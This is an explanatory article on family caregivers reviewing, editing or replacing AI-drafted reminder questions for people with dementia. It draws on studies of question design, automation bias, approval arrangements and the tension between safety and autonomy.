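# Caregiver approval and editing of AI-drafted messages for people with cognitive impairment

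## The people and steps involved in approving an AI draft

A language model (software that generates text) drafts a short reminder or question for a person with dementia or another cognitive impairment. A family member or friend acting as caregiver reads the draft and either sends it as it is, changes the wording or writes a new message. The person then sees the message, for instance on a tablet, and answers.

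The caregiver is a family member or friend who looks after the person without pay. About one in four adults in the United States cares for a loved one, according to *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026). Therapists, nurses and other paid staff are professionals, who have training and go home at the end of a shift. Lai, Beaton and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten caregivers in Canada for *From Checking to Sensemaking*, and four of them had nobody to share the work with.

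Those interviews also show why it would be useful for a model to write questions. Digital reminders prompt the person to do something but rarely establish whether it happened, so caregivers phone, visit or look for signs such as a wet towel or a microwave that is still warm. A follow-up question might spare them some of this checking. Writing a suitable question for every reminder is tedious, but a model can do it in seconds. The caregivers wanted to be able to change the wording because the model lacks information about the household.

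### Why the person cannot be the last check

The reader is the last check on most messages. For example, a patient who gets a text about an appointment he never made will ring the surgery and say so. To do that, he has to remember what he arranged, understand the text, and conclude that the surgery made the mistake. Dementia can weaken all of these abilities.

Memory loss is the best known symptom. Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, lists forgetting recently learned information, and someone who can't remember whether she did the washing can't check a message about it from memory. The clinic also lists trouble understanding words and trouble understanding or remembering steps. In a World Health Organization (WHO) interview, Katrin Seeher mentioned problems following a conversation or performing a usual task. Judgement is harder to define, but deciding that a message is wrong and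 acting on it takes the planning and weighing that psychologists call executive function, which declines along with memory. The symptoms worsen over time, according to WHO, so a person who catches errors this year may miss them next year.

Evidence of how this works at home is limited. In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) put a tablet-based reminder system into two households. In one, the tablet repeatedly prompted a man about tasks he believed he had already done. His wife reported that he would protest, and then say, "I have no idea what I really do." It is unclear whether he had done the tasks, but he couldn't tell either, and the message made him doubt himself. In the other household, the person sometimes marked a reminder as done without doing the task. A caregiver in the Canadian interviews described the same habit with spoken questions: "They'll always say yes."

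Two households and a handful of interviews can't show how common this is. People with early dementia may spot many bad messages, and any objection deserves attention. But a final check has to work without prompting, and the person's silence or agreement is poor evidence that the message was right.

### One message, from reminder to answer

A reminder might consist of the single word "Laundry". Real reminders can be just as short. For example, "Brunch" was one of the 64 household reminders that Lai and colleagues used when they simulated a process much like the one below.

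The system first assembles a prompt, which here means the text given to the model, though in dementia care the word often means a cue given to the person. The prompt contains the reminder, instructions, and a context profile with facts about the person's routines, relationships and sensitivities. It can also include a few sample messages for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting that steers the model's style without retraining. One sample might be "Is your breakfast plate empty?", which the person can answer by looking, whereas "Did you eat breakfast?" requires them to remember.

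The model returns a draft, meaning a message that the system has not yet delivered: "Is the laundry basket empty?"

This draft asks about something visible, but an empty basket shows only that the clothes have left it. They may be sitting wet in the machine or lying in a heap on the bed. A caregiver who thinks about the actual laundry will notice the problem. Because the draft is short and polite and its question seems reasonable, a caregiver who glances at it between two other jobs could easily send it. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

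Whether this matters depends on the home. Here are three imagined households, all with the same reminder and the same draft:

| What the caregiver knows | Choice | Message that goes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person only carries the clothes to the machine, and a daughter runs the wash | Approve | "Is the laundry basket empty?" |
| The person does the whole wash and hangs it up | Edit | "Is the laundry hanging on the rack?" |
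| The machine broke last night | Replace | "No washing today. Tom is coming to fix the machine." |

In the first household the draft is fine. In the second it has the right idea but refers to the wrong object, so the caregiver changes a few words. In the third any question about laundry would be a nuisance, so the caregiver writes a different message. The model could have avoided the second household's problem if the context profile had described how the washing gets done, but it could hardly have known about the machine in the third.

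Because the reminder is scheduled, all of this can happen well before the person sees it. Delivery then works roughly as it did in the two homes that Lai and Mihailidis studied. The tablet shows the reminder with three buttons: Done, Do Later and Not Done. If the person taps Done, a follow-up question can appear, which they answer by typing or by tapping a microphone and speaking. In the second household, she walks to the rack, looks, and says yes.

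In the last step of the simulated process, the model assigns the answer a concern flag of low, medium or high, depending on how critical the task is and how clear the answer is. Nobody approves this rating, although the caregiver approved the question. A plain yes about laundry would presumably rate low, and "What laundry?" somewhat higher.

Suppose the caregiver in the second household had sent the original draft. The person would look at the basket, see that it's empty and truthfully say yes. The model would rate the answer as low concern. The clothes would stay wet in the machine with no sign that anything had gone wrong, because the person had correctly answered a useless question. The only harm here would be musty laundry, but a cooking reminder could go wrong in the same way, since the answer to "Is the pan in the sink?" doesn't show whether the burner is off. A more alert or more honest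 answer wouldn't help in either case. Someone who knows what the question was for has to notice the flaw in it.

### How approval differs from monitoring and from tools for professionals

Researchers use "caregiver in the loop" for several arrangements, including some in which no caregiver reads the model's words before the person with cognitive impairment hears them.

In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture*, Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried out *Speaking Memories*, a robot system for talking about the past, in real care settings. Caregivers influence what the robot talks about by uploading photographs, stories and survey answers beforehand, but they don't approve its sentences. During the conversation, the OpenAI model GPT-4o writes each reply, and an automatic filter screens it for safety and for how much it demands of the listener. Approval before sending suits messages that can wait,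 but caregivers could hardly approve these replies because the robot responds in under six seconds.

Monitoring involves the caregiver after a message is delivered. In *Remindful*, caregivers set up the reminders themselves, and an app then gave them alerts and reports about what the person had or hadn't acknowledged. One caregiver found the alerts reassuring while she was at work. But a report arrives after the person has seen the message, so it can only help improve later messages. Someone also has to read it, and the wife in the second household told the researchers, "I don't think I have time to look at that." An approval step would also require her time, and it might delay messages until she responded.

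The most similar tool in daily use may be one for professionals. *Rememo* (Seah, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for staff who run reminiscence therapy, in which people talk about their past with the help of pictures, objects or music. Residents choose illustrated cards, such as "school" or "mahjong", and the staff member scans them with a phone. An image model then produces a picture, and a language model produces five questions to go with it. The staff member looks at the picture before deciding whether to share it, and can ask, adapt or ignore the questions.

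Five staff members at two nursing homes in Singapore used the tool for two weeks, in 26 sessions with 21 residents. When they found its questions too abstract for the residents, they simplified them or asked their own. In effect, they edited and replaced drafts without a formal approval step. Staff printed only 50 of the 151 pictures generated, but this is a poor measure of how many they rejected. Printing cost money, and some staff showed the pictures on a television or tablet instead. Some also made pictures after the session because generation was slow.

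*Rememo* shows that people who know the residents will change a model's questions when the questions don't suit, but it is unclear how far this applies to caregivers. A therapist in the room can see that a question isn't working and rephrase it immediately, so a bad draft causes only a moment of confusion, whereas a caregiver who approves a draft hours before it is delivered has to predict how the person will react. The residents in Singapore also didn't read the model's questions on a screen. Any they heard came from someone who had already decided how to word them.

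### What kinds of evidence exist

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a field trial of caregivers approving AI drafts for a person with dementia. The direct evidence comes from smaller, less complete work.

The closest thing to a test of the process is the Toronto simulation by Lai and colleagues, in which no caregiver or person with dementia used a working system. They state that nobody has yet validated their framework in deployment. *Enhancing Digital Reminder Systems for Dementia Care*, a conference abstract by Lai, Black and colleagues (2025), describes the same simulation, with 64 reminders, so it shouldn't count as a second result. In the interviews, caregivers described what they expected of such a system before they had used one. Some wanted close control over the wording, and others were happy to leave it to the AI. Both views could change after a month of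 working with real drafts.

Unlike the simulation, the *Remindful* deployment took place in real homes. The system delivered 1,123 reminders in total across two households, over four weeks in one and eight weeks in the other. The deployment provides good evidence about how messages reach people or fail to, but it didn't test caregiver review of AI drafts.

In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Wang and Yuan, 2026), 14 dementia-care experts talked to a person with dementia simulated by a language model. At each turn, the expert could pick one of four suggested replies, edit one, or type a new one. This closely resembles a caregiver's choice to approve, edit or replace an AI draft. But the experts rated how realistic the simulated person was, and no real person was there to be confused or upset by a poor reply.

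Some hospital clinicians already review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Gleason and DeGennaro (2025) looked at this practice for patients with dementia in *Evaluating ChatGPT in Portal Messaging for Dementia Care*. Like caregivers, clinicians have to judge a fluent draft that someone else will read. The comparison is weaker for the reviewer's training, and weaker still for the recipient, who in ordinary clinical messaging can often write back to say that something is wrong.

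The wider literature on dementia and conversational AI mostly covers other topics. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies published up to March 2026. Of these, 24 used robots and 12 used text chatbots, most of which were for caregivers' own use. Eight were randomised trials, and eight used language models or other generative AI. The review has no category for caregiver approval. This is only weak evidence that no trial of it exists, because the review might not have counted a reminder system with an approval step as conversational AI.

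UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) describes an ongoing trial of whether a home device helps people with cognitive impairment keep to their medication. A good result would not show whether caregivers notice faulty AI drafts in everyday use.

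## Drafting a question the person can answer

*Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Toronto simulation, gives the fullest account of how a draft is made. Two caregivers of relatives with dementia helped design the process as members of a Canadian group called Engagement of People with Lived Experience of Dementia. The researchers intended it for people with early-stage dementia, who can still read a question and respond to it.

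### From the interview to the draft

Before the AI drafts any reminders, the caregiver and the person are interviewed or fill in a questionnaire about daily routines, how the person communicates, who is who in the family, and which tasks matter most. Their answers become the context profile.

When the caregiver later sets a reminder, the system stores its type (mealtime, hygiene, appointment and so on), its text, and whether its priority is high or low. It puts these into a prompt with the profile and the set of example questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 drafts a question. The researchers wrote the initial examples with the two caregivers to give the model short, supportive questions to imitate. Questions that the caregiver edits or writes from scratch join the set and influence later drafts. The person can answer by typing, speaking, or picking from multiple-choice options, which GPT-4 also writes.

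The profile matters most when a reminder is ambiguous. The reminder "Go on a walk with Sam" doesn't show that Sam is a dog, so a model could reasonably take Sam for a grandson. It might then ask "Has Sam gone home?", which could send the person looking for a visitor who never came. The caregiver can prevent this by adding one line to the profile, "Sam is our family dog, not a person." If the profile also mentions where the lead hangs, the model can ask a much better question, such as "Is Sam's lead back on its hook?" Another reminder in the simulation, "Home and Garden show", looked like an outing but referred to a television programme.

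### Asking about something visible

The two caregivers advised asking about things the person can observe, such as the empty breakfast plate, because a question about what happened earlier relies on memory, the ability that dementia damages most.

Alzheimer's disease damages the brain structures that form new memories more than the networks that retrieve old ones, so recent events are usually the hardest to recall. A follow-up question about a reminder is nearly always about the last few minutes or hours, so it may be hard to answer. In *Features of answers to questions about recent events*, Walker, Walker and colleagues (2023) recorded 35 people answering questions from a talking head on a laptop about what they had done last weekend and what had been in the news. Thirteen had Alzheimer's disease, eight had mild cognitive impairment, and 14 were healthy. One participant with mild cognitive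 impairment sat silent for 12 seconds, said "I'm sorry I can't remember", and pressed the button for the next question. Healthy participants sometimes said that their minds had gone blank too, but then described the weekend in detail.

Conversations at home show a similar pattern. Petryk's thesis, *Effects of question type on the language of individuals with Alzheimer disease* (2007), describes a study by Small and Perry of 18 people with Alzheimer's talking with their spouses. Communication broke down after 56% of the questions about events in the person's own life, compared with 24% of those about general knowledge or the present situation. Questions about the previous three months went worse than questions about older events. Petryk's own experiment, with four women, found a smaller gap. About 78% of what they said about a general topic was on topic, compared with 68% of what they said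 about a past holiday, and one woman showed essentially no difference. But self-criticism and remarks such as "I don't know" came up only in response to the holiday questions. A question that depends on memory may get no answer and also remind the person of what they have lost.

Small and Perry also found fewer breakdowns after yes/no questions (30%) than after open ones (61%). This fits common advice to caregivers. *Methods to Enhance Verbal Communication between Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease* (Egan, Bérubé and colleagues, 2010) reports that one well-known training programme recommends closed or multiple-choice questions and simple, direct phrases. But Petryk also describes a study by Tappen and colleagues of 35 conversations between nurses and people in the middle and later stages of Alzheimer's, which found no significant difference in the length or relevance of answers to open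 and closed questions. Tappen and colleagues thought open questions might suit talk about feelings.

For checking on a task, though, a smooth conversation isn't enough. "Did you brush your teeth?" followed by "Yes" is a perfectly successful exchange even if the toothbrush has been dry for days. Lai and colleagues call this question weak partly because it allows a simple yes or no, yet most of the questions they prefer are yes/no questions too. What makes theirs better is that the person can check something before answering. Here are four of their pairs:

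| Weak question | Stronger question | What the change does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Did you brush your teeth?" | "Is your toothbrush wet from brushing?" | The person can touch the brush |
| "Did you finish cooking?" | "Is the stove knob in the off position?" | Food can be ready while the burner is still on |
| "Did you drink something?" | "Did you drink your orange juice?" | It names the drink, but still relies on memory |
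| "Did you take your medication?" | "How many pills are left in your morning pillbox?" | The caregiver can compare the count with the right number |

The orange juice question is only half an improvement. "Is your juice glass empty?" would let the person look, although someone may have poured the juice down the sink. The toothbrush question works only until the bristles dry, and wet bristles may just mean that somebody rinsed them. A visible object gives only indirect evidence that the task was done, and the strength of that evidence varies by household.

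Which questions a person can answer also depends on the stage of the illness. *Conversations with an Alzheimer's Patient* analyses 518 questions from five conversations between a researcher and a woman called Elsie. As Elsie's language declined, the researcher asked more about nearby things and used more questions that Elsie could answer with a yes or no, or by doing something instead of speaking. The paper covers only one questioner adapting to one person, so it doesn't establish which questions work best, but it suggests that an example set written for early dementia won't keep suiting the same person as the illness progresses.

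### Being specific without guessing

One reminder in the simulation was to pick somebody up from a GO station, a stop on Toronto's regional transit network. GPT-4 drafted the question "Is your car ready for the drive to the GO station?", although the reminder didn't mention a car. Someone who no longer drives might go looking for the keys, and someone who does drive could answer yes without having picked up the visitor. A draft should not add details, such as a car, companion or shopping list, that are in neither the reminder nor the profile.

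Vague questions cause trouble as well. *An Automated Approach to Examining Conversational Dynamics between People with Dementia* includes an exchange in which someone asks a person with dementia, "Did you drive there, or did you live up that way?" The person replies "Hmm?", and the speaker asks again, this time saying "to work". A tablet that displays a fixed question can't reword it this way, so a draft like "Did you put it away?" should name the object instead of saying "it".

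People with dementia make the same complaint about written questions. In *Co-Designing and Evaluating a Multimodal Digital Application to Enable People With Dementia*, Kernaghan, Egan and colleagues (2026) developed a quality-of-life questionnaire with five people with dementia and two caregivers before a larger group evaluated it. The term "physical health" confused participants, one of whom asked, "Are you asking about dementia? or how [is] the rest of me?" They also objected to "lately", because they couldn't tell whether it meant today, the past week or the time since the last questionnaire. They preferred questions about the present, which is a second reason to ask what is on the table now instead of what happened this morning.

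*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia in Completing Activities* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with physical objects that supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked 11 people with dementia, seated at a table with ten household objects, to follow instructions on a tablet. Caregivers rated an instruction useful if the person carried out the task or came close. Instructions for drinking water, brushing teeth and putting on a mask were rated useful in about 80% of trials, compared with 59% for "Put on something warm" and 53% for "Turn on the television". The researchers' explanation is that the glass, toothbrush and mask matched the instruction directly, whereas the person had to work out that "something warm" meant the scarf, or that the television required the remote control. This is plausible, but they didn't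 test it with a more direct instruction such as "Put on your scarf".

Naming a specific thing can make a question clearer, but it risks assuming something false. "Your orange juice" is clearer than "something" only if the person has orange juice in the morning, and the question is wrong on a day when the carton is empty. The profile solves much of this problem because the model can safely name an object when somebody has supplied the fact. Otherwise, the model should stay close to the words of the reminder. Even this can fail if the caregiver doesn't write the way the person talks. One of the two caregivers in Toronto said the person in their care wouldn't have understood the word "brunch".

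### Leaving out what upsets the person

Some distress is hard to predict from the reminder. A person who fixates on time may become anxious about "Brush your teeth for 2 minutes", so the Toronto caregivers suggested asking "Are your teeth clean?" instead. That is a weaker check than feeling the toothbrush, but it may suit this person better. Participants in the study by Kernaghan and colleagues objected to the word "marriage" on a results page. They also wanted questions about marriage or friends to be optional, and hidden when they didn't apply.

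A model can't infer these sensitivities, so the profile has to include them. At every turn, the reminiscence robot built by Zhao and colleagues looks up the person's emotional triggers, meaningful activities and caregiving preferences. It puts these into a prompt template with what the person has just said and estimates of their mood from face and voice. A reminder system that drafts its questions hours ahead has no such estimates, so only the caregiver can take into account a bad night's sleep or an argument at lunch.

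### What the simulation measured

Lai and colleagues took their 64 reminders from an earlier study in which two caregivers each used a digital reminder system at home for two weeks. The first household's 27 reminders averaged 29 characters. The second household's 37 averaged 11.5, and many were one or two words, such as "Groceries" or "Meal Prep". The reminders covered appointments, hygiene, meals, social events and safety. The researchers left out medication reminders to avoid giving incorrect health advice, so the pillbox question in the table above is an illustration that they didn't test.

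No caregiver or person with dementia used the system. Instead, the researchers ran the steps by hand with short computer scripts. They had GPT-4 draft questions twice, once from the reminder alone and once with details they already knew about each household, which stood in for the interview. Each question's score was the number of checklist criteria it met, out of 12. The paper doesn't state who did the scoring, but presumably the researchers did. Its checklist has only 11 criteria, and the twelfth, "clarity without context", appears only in the results.

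All the drafts met the criteria for clarity, conciseness, supportive tone and encouraging engagement, with or without the household details. The other eight varied:

| Share of drafts meeting the criterion | Longer reminders, no details | Longer reminders, with details | Short reminders, no details | Short reminders, with details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder specificity | 56% | 74% | 46% | 57% |
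| Memory independence | 57% | 75% | 62% | 70% |
| Support for recall | 67% | 74% | 57% | 59% |
| Contextual relevance | 78% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Avoidance of assumptions | 74% | 74% | 70% | 86% |
| Avoidance of irrelevance | 100% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Clarity without context | 85% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| Focus on task completion | 74% | 78% | 65% | 68% |

The details mostly helped, but the numbers are small. The paper reports a 33.3% increase in reminder specificity for the longer reminders, or five more drafts out of 27. For the short ones, the increase was four more out of 37. The researchers say they had too few data for statistical validation, so "significantly" in their summary shouldn't be read in its statistical sense.

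The reminder specificity score is also hard to interpret. For this checklist item, scorers judged whether a more detailed reminder could make the question clearer. A "yes" sounds like a criticism, so the rise in the score is an improvement only if scorers gave the point for a "no". They probably did, since the paper treats the rise as an improvement, but the paper doesn't explain how the item was scored.

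Avoidance of irrelevance fell from 100% to 93% for the longer reminders, a difference of two drafts. That could be chance, or it could be a side effect of the extra details, since the model may mention any fact in its prompt where it doesn't belong. The same measure rose in the other household, so the simulation can't show which explanation is right. Still, the paper warns against overloading the model with context. One precaution would be to include only facts relevant to the reminder, leaving out the dog, for example, when the question is about the dentist.

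The lowest scores are more worrying than that drop. Even with household details, 41% of the drafts for the short reminders failed the criterion on recall support, meaning they asked the person to remember something without help. Nearly a third didn't focus on whether the task was done. Supporting recall and checking on the task are the question's two purposes. GPT-4's drafts were consistently polite and brief, which makes them look finished, but they were much less consistent in asking questions that would get a useful answer.

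A current model would probably follow the wording rules more consistently than GPT-4, but it would still lack any fact that nobody had entered.

The checklist came from the same caregivers' advice as the sample questions, so a high score means that GPT-4 followed the advice. The simulation didn't measure whether people with dementia can answer these questions correctly. Because every criterion counts equally, a question with a fatal flaw can still earn most of the points. The question about the laundry basket scored 8 out of 12, although the researchers recognised its flaw.

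### Why one-word reminders gained less

Lai and colleagues conclude that context can't make up for a vague reminder. Their table supports this for specificity, which rose 18 percentage points for the longer reminders and 11 for the short ones. This is probably because a profile describes the person in general, while the missing information is about the particular task. For example, "Go on a walk with Sam" already names the activity, so the profile only has to identify Sam, whereas "Groceries" doesn't name an activity.

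The short reminders did improve in other ways. The share of drafts that avoided assumptions rose from 70% to 86%, presumably because the household details replaced some of the model's guesses. The average total score across all twelve criteria rose from about 9.4 to 10.1 for the short reminders and from 9.9 to 10.4 for the longer ones. The short reminders still scored lower, but they gained slightly more overall, even though the paper describes their improvement as minor. Household details seem to help more with preventing wrong guesses than with revealing what the caregiver meant.

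In an imagined household, a son called Luis types "Groceries" as a reminder for his mother. That word alone doesn't indicate whether she is supposed to write a list, go to the shop or put the food away. The model drafts "Did you buy everything on your list?" This question assumes that she had a list and went to the shop, and she has to remember both to answer it.

Now suppose the profile includes three facts: Luis brings the shopping every Tuesday and leaves it on the kitchen table, his mother puts it away, and she worries about money. The model can then avoid mentioning the shopping trip or the cost. It drafts "Did you put away the shopping Luis brought?" This asks about the right task, but she still has to remember doing it. If the example set includes "Is your breakfast plate empty?", the model follows that pattern and drafts "Are the shopping bags empty?", which she can answer by looking.

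This draft has the same flaw as the laundry basket question. She may have emptied the bags onto the counter, where the milk is getting warm. Luis doesn't much care where the rice ends up, so he changes the draft to "Is the milk in the fridge?", which she can answer by opening the door and looking. The question works only if he bought milk this week. Luis knows whether he did, but the model doesn't have that information.

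Luis could also have taken a few more seconds to write a fuller reminder. "Put the milk and meat in the fridge" gives the model a task, two objects and a place. It is also a clearer instruction for his mother, even if the system never asks a follow-up question. When a caregiver types a single word, a system could ask how they would check that the task was done. Many caregivers could answer immediately because they already make such checks.

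### Presenting the question

A good question can still be hard to understand if it is too long or oddly worded. Petryk's thesis describes an experiment by Tomoeda, Bayles and Boone in which 13 people with Alzheimer's followed recorded commands to arrange coloured tokens. They did best with sentences of four to six words and worse with eight or more, while the speed of the recording made no significant difference. By that measure, "Is the stove knob in the off position?" is long at eight words, and "Is the stove knob at off?" has six. The word count is only a guide, because the experiment used commands about tokens rather than questions about everyday things. Natural wording matters too. Another draft in the Toronto simulation was "Are the soil surfaces in the flower pots damp?", which is about something visible but isn't how people talk.

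Reading the text aloud probably helps. In the experiment with household objects, Cannings and colleagues combined text, icons or photographs with a spoken instruction, a symbolic sound or silence. The spoken instruction made a prompt significantly more useful, while the type of picture or text made no significant difference. But when Kernaghan and colleagues had participants vote on features, voice options mostly ranked low, and larger, bolder type came top in the first round. The researchers had been magnifying the screen to 150% so that people could read it. The two results can be reconciled because Cannings and colleagues measured whether people carried out a task, while Kernaghan and colleagues collected preferences, and most of their participants who described their skills were fairly confident with technology. Showing the question in large type and offering to read it aloud would serve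 both groups.

The screen should also show one question at a time. Participants in the questionnaire study gave this moderate priority. The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, also advises asking one question at a time when talking with someone in the middle stage of Alzheimer's, and giving them plenty of time to respond. "Have you eaten, and is the stove off?" is a bad draft because a yes could answer either question.

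People differ in how finely a task should be divided for them. In a second experiment, Cannings and colleagues had nine people wash their hands or make a sandwich with one, three or seven instructions. Caregivers rated most instructions useful in every version, but they told the person what to do less often when the steps were smaller. Seven steps were too many for some people; one woman wanted to turn on the tap to rinse before the tablet had reached that step. The preferred level of detail belongs in the context profile, and it may differ between a lifelong habit like handwashing and a less familiar task.

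The person also has to notice the question. In a third experiment, with 17 people, an alert announced a colouring activity on the tablet. Independent raters judged from the videos that the person started without help in 43% of trials, while caregivers recorded 63% in their notebooks. Adding a voice or a flashing screen to the tone made no difference. Many participants were already sitting at the tablet waiting, so someone in another room would probably miss more alerts.

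The severity of dementia made a large difference throughout. In the first experiment, caregivers rated between 74% and 81% of prompts useful for people with mild to moderate dementia, but only 37% useful for people with severe dementia. All these prompts told people to do something, often with a caregiver beside them, and none asked afterwards whether they had done it. There is even less direct evidence on follow-up questions. Egan and colleagues found only 13 experimental studies of ways to improve communication with people with Alzheimer's, and eight of those tested memory books, which hold photographs and short facts about the person's life.

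## Deciding who approves and what the person decides

The Toronto process sends every draft to one caregiver, as do the other examples so far. A designer could instead have the person approve the drafts, alone or with the caregiver, or give the job to several relatives or a professional. Whoever approves the drafts also decides which questions the person should have to answer, such as ones about the stove.

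### How people react to needing someone's approval

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It covers 45 people with cognitive impairment who used medical chatbots, cognitive training tools, health apps or companion chatbots. The researchers interviewed 31 of them, all with mild or moderate impairment. Caregivers and doctors described the other 14, including all 11 people with severe impairment.

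Some of these systems brought in another person before the user could act. The researchers call this "human oversight embedding", which means designing a system so that at critical moments a caregiver, doctor or other responsible person has to confirm, interpret or take over. One system prompted a 70-year-old man to show its advice to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do. Some health apps could send abnormal readings straight to caregivers.

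A 60-year-old man with mild impairment used an app with a much stricter approval rule. When it asked him whether to change the time of a reminder, he thought he could just press the button, but the app also had to recognise a second person's face before making the change. Meng and colleagues suggest that this check let the activity continue safely when he might have struggled alone. In his own account, however, he mentions no struggle, only that the button didn't work. The check makes some sense if the reminder was for a medicine with strict timing, but not if it was for a television programme.

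Almost all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described some conflict between the safeguards and their independence. One man said he could decide some things himself, but the system still told him to consult his family: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she used to do alone now took many steps and forced her to involve other people. She called the accessibility features "big barriers". But a man with moderate impairment said that getting so little information would once have made him angry, but it suited him now that he could feel himself slowing down.

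Accounts of people with severe impairment contain almost no complaints, but all of those accounts come from someone other than the person. One caregiver said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues say she may have been content, used to the system, or no longer able to object. They add that people with severe impairment used the systems less and had caregivers who handled the awkward steps for them. A system that sends messages for approval could produce the same lack of complaints, and a caregiver could easily mistake it for success.

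The study is better evidence of why people object than of how many would. Its interview guide contained themes similar to the categories in its findings, so participants may have talked about family approval partly because the interviewers raised it. Most of the systems in the study also differed from the one described here, in which the caregiver acts before the person has seen anything.

### Protection and the dignity of risk

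People who favour protection worry that a fluent but wrong answer could harm somebody who can't check it. One doctor in the study feared that unsuitable information would enter patients' minds and said, "We need to stop it at the source." Another said that when doctors are involved, at least somebody is accountable. A check can also help a person continue an activity. For example, a daughter who trusts the questions on the tablet may let her father go on cooking when she would otherwise have disconnected the stove.

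The opposing view, known as the dignity of risk, is that people with cognitive disabilities should keep making choices and accepting reasonable risks instead of having others shield them from all risk. Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis for this view. Adults without dementia also forget the washing, burn the rice and ignore good advice, and they don't need an app to scan a relative's face before they can act. Meng and colleagues accept that caregiver control may be right in severe impairment, but they object to applying it to everyone. They argue that mild impairment should modify a person's authority over their own life, and that uniform oversight treats it as a reason to remove that authority.

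Approval before delivery is easier to defend than the face check, because it restricts only the model's messages and leaves the person free to act. When Luis, the imagined son from the groceries example, corrects a muddled question about the milk, his mother loses nothing. But Luis also decides which parts of her life she has to report on. If she gets five questions a day about her fridge, teeth and stove, he is still checking up on her, however well the questions are worded. She may prefer to be asked less, even if her milk occasionally goes sour.

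The two sides would probably agree about messages concerning a gas burner or a television programme, but they disagree about the cases in between, when nobody knows how well the person would cope. In those cases, the likely harm from a bad message and whether anyone could undo it seem better guides than the diagnosis. A badly worded question about brunch would confuse someone for a minute, so a person with mild impairment could reasonably refuse to have a relative read it first.

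Meng and colleagues recommend relaxing oversight when someone consistently shows sound judgement on lower-stakes decisions. They also suggest adjusting oversight automatically, using signs such as how long a person takes to respond. This is riskier because a slow answer may result from a bad night's sleep, and the software would need to monitor the person more closely to set how much freedom they have. A caregiver and the person can make the same adjustment by talking about it.

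### Matching the approver to the person and the message

No study has compared different approvers, so the table below rests mostly on reasoning from what each one knows.

| Approver | Mild impairment | Moderate impairment | Severe impairment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person alone | Keeps control, and can choose topics and wording in advance | Can still say what is annoying or upsetting, but may miss factual errors | Can't reliably catch errors, though distress should still stop a message |
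| The person with the caregiver | Combines the person's preferences with a second check | Works if the choices are few and concrete | The person's reactions inform the caregiver's decision |
| One caregiver | Suits risky messages, if the person agrees | Fast, and draws on knowledge of the household | Often the only practical choice, but nobody checks the caregiver |
| Several relatives | Cover for absences, at a cost to privacy | May notice one another's mistakes | Provide a second opinion when the person no longer objects |
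| A professional | Suits clinical content | Suits clinical content and family disputes | Also helps when no suitable relative exists |

The person alone is an odd choice for approving individual drafts, because reading a draft is much the same as receiving it, and a confusing question will already have confused them. Someone with mild impairment could instead approve questions in batches, in advance. For example, Luis's mother could look at three ways of asking about the shopping, pick the one she likes and cross out the one that makes her feel like a child. The model would then have to stay close to her choice, and somebody else would still need to check details that change, such as whether Luis bought milk that week.

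Deciding together is probably the best starting point in mild impairment. *Designing Technology to Support Greater Participation of People Living with Dementia* reports interviews and focus groups with five people with early-stage dementia, four of their caregivers and five health professionals. Two of its three main themes were shared decision-making and the learning of helplessness, which usually means that people stop attempting things they could still do because others keep doing them. The study is small and didn't test an approval system, but it suggests that a person whose caregiver handles everything may get out of the habit of deciding.

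Joint approval can also be a formality. A caregiver who asks "This is fine, isn't it?" will usually get a yes, and the Canadian caregivers already knew that such a yes can mean little. Asking which of two wordings is better gives the person an actual choice. By the moderate stage, the person may not want to deal with more than that, and the caregiver will have to check the facts.

A single caregiver can approve a draft quickly and may know about recent events at home, such as the washing machine breaking last night. But that caregiver has limited time, and no one else is there to notice a bad decision. Sharing the job among relatives helps with both problems, but if a draft goes to three siblings at once, each may assume that another has read it properly. It would be safer to make one relative responsible for each day's drafts and name a deputy. The person should also have a say in who joins,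 because every extra approver learns private details such as how often she brushes her teeth.

Professionals inspire trust, but they know less about the household than family caregivers do. *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* (Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 caregivers of hospice patients with dementia and nine hospice staff. One caregiver said she would trust an AI tool if the hospice team presented it, because the team would almost have given it "their seal of approval". But a nurse in the same study described having to ask families about a patient's history to work out what the patient meant. A nurse can recommend a system without knowing whether "Sam" is a dog. The participants were mostly discussing hypothetical tools for the end of life, so their trust might not extend to daily reminders. Still, a professional is the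 right person to approve a message about swallowing difficulties, and may be the only approver available to someone who lives alone and has no close family.

When impairment is severe, whether to send a message at all may matter more than who approves it. Caregivers in the study by Meng and colleagues described uses that had shrunk to checking reminders or showing the next step. A follow-up question doesn't help someone who can't act on it, however well it is edited. Families will have to revisit the arrangement as dementia progresses and needs change.

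### When the caregiver and the person want different things

Approval by a relative works only if the relative wants roughly what the person wants. In an earlier study summarised in slides by Berridge (2024), Berridge and Wetle asked older adults and their adult children about location tracking, motion sensors and web cameras in the home. Whenever a parent and child disagreed, the child was the one in favour. One quotation in the slides reads, "I would love it and my mom would hate it." All the children also underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices' basic functions.

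The study was about older adults in general, and a child's doubts may be better founded when the parent has dementia. But its findings give a reason to distrust "she wouldn't understand" as grounds for leaving someone out of the decision. Berridge suggests that caregivers also avoid involving the person because the conversation is difficult, especially when the two may not agree.

Follow-up questions can become a form of surveillance. "Did you enjoy your walk?" sounds friendly, but Luis may send it to find out whether his mother has been out alone. Requiring Luis's approval doesn't prevent this, because he is the one who wants the information. Löbe and Petersen write in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* that assistive technology can increase independence and improve quality of life, but can also invade privacy and make unequal relationships more unequal.

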